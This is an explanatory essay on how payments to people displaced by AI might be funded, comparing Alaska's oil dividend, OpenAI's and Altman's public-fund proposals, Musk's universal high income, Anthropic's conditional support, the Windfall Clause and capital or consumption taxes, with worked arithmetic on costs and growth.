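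The final figure was lower still. Nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due $1,000 each and a further $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 dividend takes about 15% of what legislators could draw from the fund. War in Iran had pushed the price of Alaskan oil above $100 a barrel, but legislators put most of the windfall into schools, building projects and other services. The Republican Will Stapp objected that the state was "absolutely swimming in money", according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. In September, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026) reported that schools received $115 million that depended on the oil price.

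The 2025 dividend was $1,000, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD; vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025). The first dividend, in 1982, was the same amount, but American prices have more than tripled since then. Alaskans' self-interest has kept the dividend going for 44 years but has not protected its size.

Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that smaller dividends hurt poorer families most. A dividend of $1,200 per person instead of $3,800 costs a family of four $10,400 a year. That is about a fifth of the income of a family earning $50,000 and under 3% for one earning $400,000. An income tax could pay for the same schools and take more from the rich. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because poorer families also rely more on public schools and health care, so a larger dividend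 paid for by cutting those might not leave them better off.

Voters who receive a cheque and pay no income tax have reason to resist smaller cheques and new taxes. This tempts legislators to spend savings, skip the inflation transfer or hope for high oil prices, and the cost falls on later Alaskans who cannot vote yet. Legislators cannot spend the principal, though, because voters put it out of their reach before the fund grew large.

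### Altman and OpenAI: a share of the companies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has favoured shared ownership since at least 2021, when he wrote an essay on the subject. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, which they would pay by giving shares to a public fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every American adult would receive a yearly payment in money and shares.

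A company worth $1 trillion would hand over new shares worth $25 billion in the first year. It would not need to pay cash, but its existing owners would hold a slightly smaller share of the company. If the public kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years and half after 28.

Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. He started with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in value, and subtracted 15% because taxing them would make them less attractive to own. A 2.5% annual tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult. The arithmetic is correct, but the tax would fall on nearly every large company and all private land, so AI companies would provide only part of the money.

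He has moved further away from cash payments since financing the American basic income trial. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he said in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough. He prefers a public fund or "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a share of the computing power that runs AI and can use it, sell it or give it away. Compute would at least let people make something, which a cheque does not do directly. But many people would sell their share, and nobody would need those people any more than before.

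In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a Public Wealth Fund to invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. Every citizen would have a stake and could receive some of the returns directly. The paper left it to governments and AI companies to decide where the money would come from. According to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*, the paper also suggested taxing firms that replace workers with machines, and relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and company profits. It called for affordable access to AI as well. The paper describes all of these ideas as "early and exploratory", and OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them.

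A more specific offer came out during the summer. OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 1% to 5% of its shares to start such a fund without using taxpayers' money, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman then suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5%, Moon (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. President Trump was interested in a public stake and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50%, but no legal mechanism existed for either, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

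Critics distrust OpenAI's motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats the April paper largely as advertising, published while OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making money. A government that owns 5% of a company loses money when it restricts that company, and so would citizens expecting a dividend from it. However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in its paper that the gains could end up with a few firms "like OpenAI", and its offer could be worth accepting even if it is self-interested.

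One of OpenAI's owners, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, already has a public purpose. Its shares were worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone*. Spending 4% of that each year would provide about 63 cents per person on Earth. However, the foundation makes charitable grants, and nobody has a right to a share of the money.

### Musk's universal high income

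Elon Musk promises larger payments than anyone else, with less explanation of where the money would come from. In April 2026 he wrote that a "universal high income", paid through cheques from the federal government, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (Colliander, 2026, *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*). He wants this income to be well above a basic one. He repeated his prediction of a universal high income at the White House in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). He has also said that people will have no need to save.

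Musk thinks the payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce so many more goods (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). Prices can stay level if output grows as fast as spending. But suppose the government created $4.1 trillion a year, enough to pay each person $12,000. Americans held about $22 trillion in cash and bank deposits at the end of 2025, so the money supply would grow by about 18% in the first year. If people kept spending money at the usual rate, output would also have to grow by about 18% to keep prices level. The American economy usually grows by 2 or 3% a year.

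Even if robots made goods plentiful, they could not add houses around a lake with no room left to build. Extra money would bid up the price of anything scarce. The government could take money back through taxes, but then some people would be paying for the cheques, and Musk would have to specify which people.

### Anthropic's conditional support

Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports payments only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale. He writes in a 2026 essay on AI policy, which Knight quotes, that a significant fraction of workers would then probably need long-term income support. Governments could pay for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains.

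Paying only people who had lost work because of AI would be much cheaper than paying everyone. If a quarter of the American labour force of about 170 million received $12,000 a year, the cost would be about $510 billion. But officials would have to decide who qualified, which would be hard for cases such as graduates who had never been hired and so had no job to lose. People who still worked might also resent those who were paid without working. If AI displaced nearly everyone, the scheme would become universal anyway.

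Anthropic had published a longer list in October 2025, in *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*. The company collected ideas from outside economists, without endorsing them all, and sorted them by how severe the disruption might be. Grants for on-the-job training would make sense in almost any case. If AI displaced a moderate number of people, governments could retrain them and tax computing power or the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models produce. The list included public funds holding shares in AI companies, and new taxes on consumption or business wealth, only for the fastest changes. Retraining offers people something besides money, but only while there are jobs to train for.

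### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, when no AI company made large profits, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by a company to share any enormous profits it might make. Signing would cost the company little while such profits looked unlikely, and would earn it goodwill. The money would go to humanity broadly, which makes this the only major proposal here that plainly includes a garment worker in Dhaka.

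O'Keefe and colleagues measured profit as a share of everything the world produces in a year, now about $120 trillion. In their example, a company would give nothing from profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and half of profit above 10%. The most profitable companies today earn roughly 0.1%, so they would owe little or nothing.

A company that earned 5% of world output, or $6 trillion, would owe about $970 billion. That is about $118 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. The money would matter to a family in a very poor country, but not to the accountant in Ohio. The rates are only illustrative, and a company that expected to earn trillions could promise much more.

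A contract to share AI profits is harder to undo than a yearly budget decision because a court can enforce it. Its weakness is that signing is voluntary. A rival that did not sign could keep all its profits, and a company that did sign might move valuable business into a separate firm. A company richer than most governments might also no longer be deterred by courts.

### What each proposal would promise

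| | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it | How secure it is | Besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | A fund built on oil royalties | Residents of at least a year | Nothing, it is yearly | Legislators set the amount each year | Nothing |
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | American adults | A company passes a set value | Altman suggested constitutional limits on the tax rate | Company shares |
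| OpenAI's fund | Undecided, perhaps AI companies | Every citizen | None stated | Undecided | Access to AI, proposed separately |
| Musk | The US Treasury | Americans | Unemployment caused by AI | Congress could stop it | Nothing |
| Amodei | AI companies or investors | Workers without work | A large, permanent fall in demand for labour | Congress could stop it | Nothing in this proposal |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | People worldwide | Profits above about 0.1% of world output | A binding contract | Nothing required |

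Most of these plans would pay Americans for the success of companies that sell worldwide. OpenAI wrote that solutions must "ultimately be global", but a stake held by the US government would naturally pay American citizens. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, points to call-centre and data workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines, who are exposed to automation and often have little public support to fall back on. The article describes an "automation dividend", a tax on productivity gains from AI, which would help these workers if their own governments could collect it from companies that may be in California.

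None of the payments would make the people who receive them needed by others. OpenAI's offer of access to AI comes closest, because someone might use cheap AI to start a business. Governments could also combine any of these plans with volunteering programmes or a job guarantee.

A payment's security also depends on its legal form. A government that holds all the shares can stop the dividend whenever it no longer fears voters, which is the danger in the oil states. Shares that people owned outright, as Imas prefers, would be harder to take back, though people might sell them early and have nothing later. Alaska's constitution protects the savings but not the dividend, and the dividend has shrunk, which suggests that a constitution should protect both.

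### The arithmetic

The United States has about 340 million people and produced about $31 trillion of goods and services in 2025. Paying everyone $12,000 a year, as much as the American basic income trial paid, would cost

$12,000 × 340 million ≈ $4.1 trillion.

That is 13% of the country's output and nearly four fifths of what the federal government collected in taxes in 2025. The figure overstates how much money would be redistributed. A surgeon who received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax would break even, though the government would still have to collect the tax.

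A fund could pay instead. If it paid out 4% of its value each year, a little less than Alaska's limit, it would need to hold

$4.08 trillion ÷ 0.04 = $102 trillion.

The companies on the American stock market were together worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. The table shows what some smaller sources would pay each American, assuming the funds pay out 4%.

| Source | Dollars per American per year |
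|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $850 billion | 5 |
| 50% of OpenAI, as Sanders wants | 50 |
| All of Anthropic's revenue | 200 |
| A fund that owned the entire US stock market | 8,200 |

The Anthropic figure is four times the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to a securities filing Fortune reported on in November. This far overstates what the company could share, because it has to pay for its computers and staff out of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it had no profit to share.

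Anthropic's growth is the better argument for taking these plans seriously. Its revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier. At that pace, it would take less than two years to grow another 60-fold, which would equal the cost of paying every American $12,000. At the slower rate of the latest quarter, when revenue rose by 47%, it would take a little under three years. However, a government could not take all of a company's revenue. If it took a fifth, AI companies would need $20 trillion of revenue to cover the payments, about two thirds of everything the United States now produces in a year. That could happen only if AI had taken over much of the economy or made it far larger.

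Altman's 5% donations would not be enough to fund a basic income, even with very fast growth. For a 5% stake to be worth $102 trillion, the companies together would have to be worth about $2,000 trillion, or 17 times the world's yearly output. A public fund large enough to pay a basic income would need to own much more than 5% of the AI companies, or invest far beyond them.

### Taxing spending and capital

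Taxes could finance payments sooner than a fund could, but revenue from current taxes might fall just when people needed the money. Most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask what governments should tax as wages disappear.

They suggest taxing consumption first. People whose income comes from shares still buy things, and a tax on spending does not discourage them from investing in the meantime. American consumers spend about $21 trillion a year, so a 20% tax on all of it would raise about $4.2 trillion if nobody changed their spending, just enough to cover the $12,000 payments. Someone who spent $30,000 would pay $6,000 in tax and come out $6,000 ahead, while someone who spent $300,000 would end up $48,000 behind.

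Korinek and Lockwood think a tax on people's spending could fail later on. AI systems might produce most of the economy's output and use more and more of it to build chips, power stations and further AI. If people consumed only a small part of that output, the tax would raise little relative to the size of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves.

The economists compare taxing AI capital to harvesting. If a village catches too many fish this year, fewer are left to breed. Similarly, money a government takes from growing AI capital cannot be reinvested, so a high tax today leaves less to tax later. How much to take depends on how patient people are. Someone who has just lost her job and cannot pay the rent has good reason to prefer a higher tax now.

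A tax on robots, computing power or tokens is simpler to explain and could begin immediately. But it raises costs for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and it may push data centres abroad. Taxing what owners earn or spend interferes less with useful applications of AI. O'Neill and colleagues explain that post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth for its own sake, favour a wealth tax combined with a basic income if AI displaces labour.

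### Capital in the 22nd century

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue for taxing capital in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The economist Thomas Piketty predicted that wealth will keep concentrating unless governments redistribute it. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past but would be right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

Machines have so far needed people to run them. If a bakery with five bakers buys a sixth oven, the oven adds little because nobody is free to use it. Owners who keep investing therefore earn less on each new machine, and bakers become more valuable. Once robots can bake, the owner can buy a robot with each new oven. Returns then need not fall for lack of workers, and nearly all income could go to whoever owns the machines.

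Small differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose capital earns 10% a year after inflation. One family has $1 million and reinvests all its returns. Another has $100,000 and spends most of its returns, so its wealth grows by only 2% a year. The first family starts out ten times as rich. After thirty years it has about $17.4 million and the second has about $181,000, so it is 96 times as rich. A family with nothing to invest stays at zero. The richest tenth of Americans already own 93% of shares, according to Gardels.

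Trammell and Patel conclude that preventing extreme inequality would require a steeply progressive tax on capital or the income from it. Countries would have to agree on the tax, because capital could leave a country that acted alone. They also worry that poor countries, which have often grown richer by offering investors cheap labour, would lose that advantage.

Critics question the future the essay describes more than its arithmetic. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts in *AI and the Human Condition* that today's property rights would survive in such a future, and expects people to keep wanting things made by other people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Dos Capital* that the argument assumes humans will stay in control of machines that outperform them at everything. He thinks that if people did keep control, even those with a small share could be very well off.

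The last point answers the fear of poverty well, provided everyone has some share, but it doesn't answer Laine's worry about comfort without influence. Thompson's doubt about property rights could also support the proposal, because if ownership will be renegotiated anyway, people would do better to settle the terms early.

The critics do not solve the practical problem of getting countries to agree on a tax. Agreement is possible, since nearly 140 countries and territories backed a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits in 2021. But American companies have since won exemptions from much of it, which is a bad sign for a tax that would fall most heavily on American AI companies.

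### How much growth would help

Paying everyone in the United States $12,000 a year would require very large taxes at the economy's current size, but fast growth would make it easy. In the table, the population and the payment's buying power stay the same for twenty years.

| Yearly growth | US output after 20 years, in today's dollars | Cost of $12,000 each, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $46 trillion | 8.9% |
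| 5% | $82 trillion | 5.0% |
| 10% | $208 trillion | 2.0% |
| 20% | $1,190 trillion | 0.3% |

Growth of 2% is close to the usual US rate. No large country has sustained 20%, but none has had machines that could do nearly all work. At 10%, paying everyone would cost a smaller share of output than the United States now spends on its armed forces.

The high income Musk describes would also become possible. If "high" means $60,000 per person a year, it would cost $20.4 trillion annually, about two thirds of present output. After twenty years of 10% annual growth, it would cost just under a tenth of output.

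People might still lose their jobs in the first few years, when the economy was only slightly larger and a public fund had barely begun to grow. A scheme that paid only from investment returns would give the first people to lose their jobs almost nothing. Alaska's fund, which was not designed to replace wages, paid its first dividend five years after its first deposit. A government could borrow against future growth or tax heavily for a while to make earlier payments.

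People might not be satisfied with $12,000 by then, either. At 10% growth, output per person would rise nearly sevenfold in twenty years. A payment that kept pace would rise to about $81,000 and still cost 13% of output. Growth makes it cheap to keep people fed and housed, but it doesn't reduce the cost of giving them the same share of output, so voters and owners would still have to fight over that share, even in a country with more than enough for everyone.
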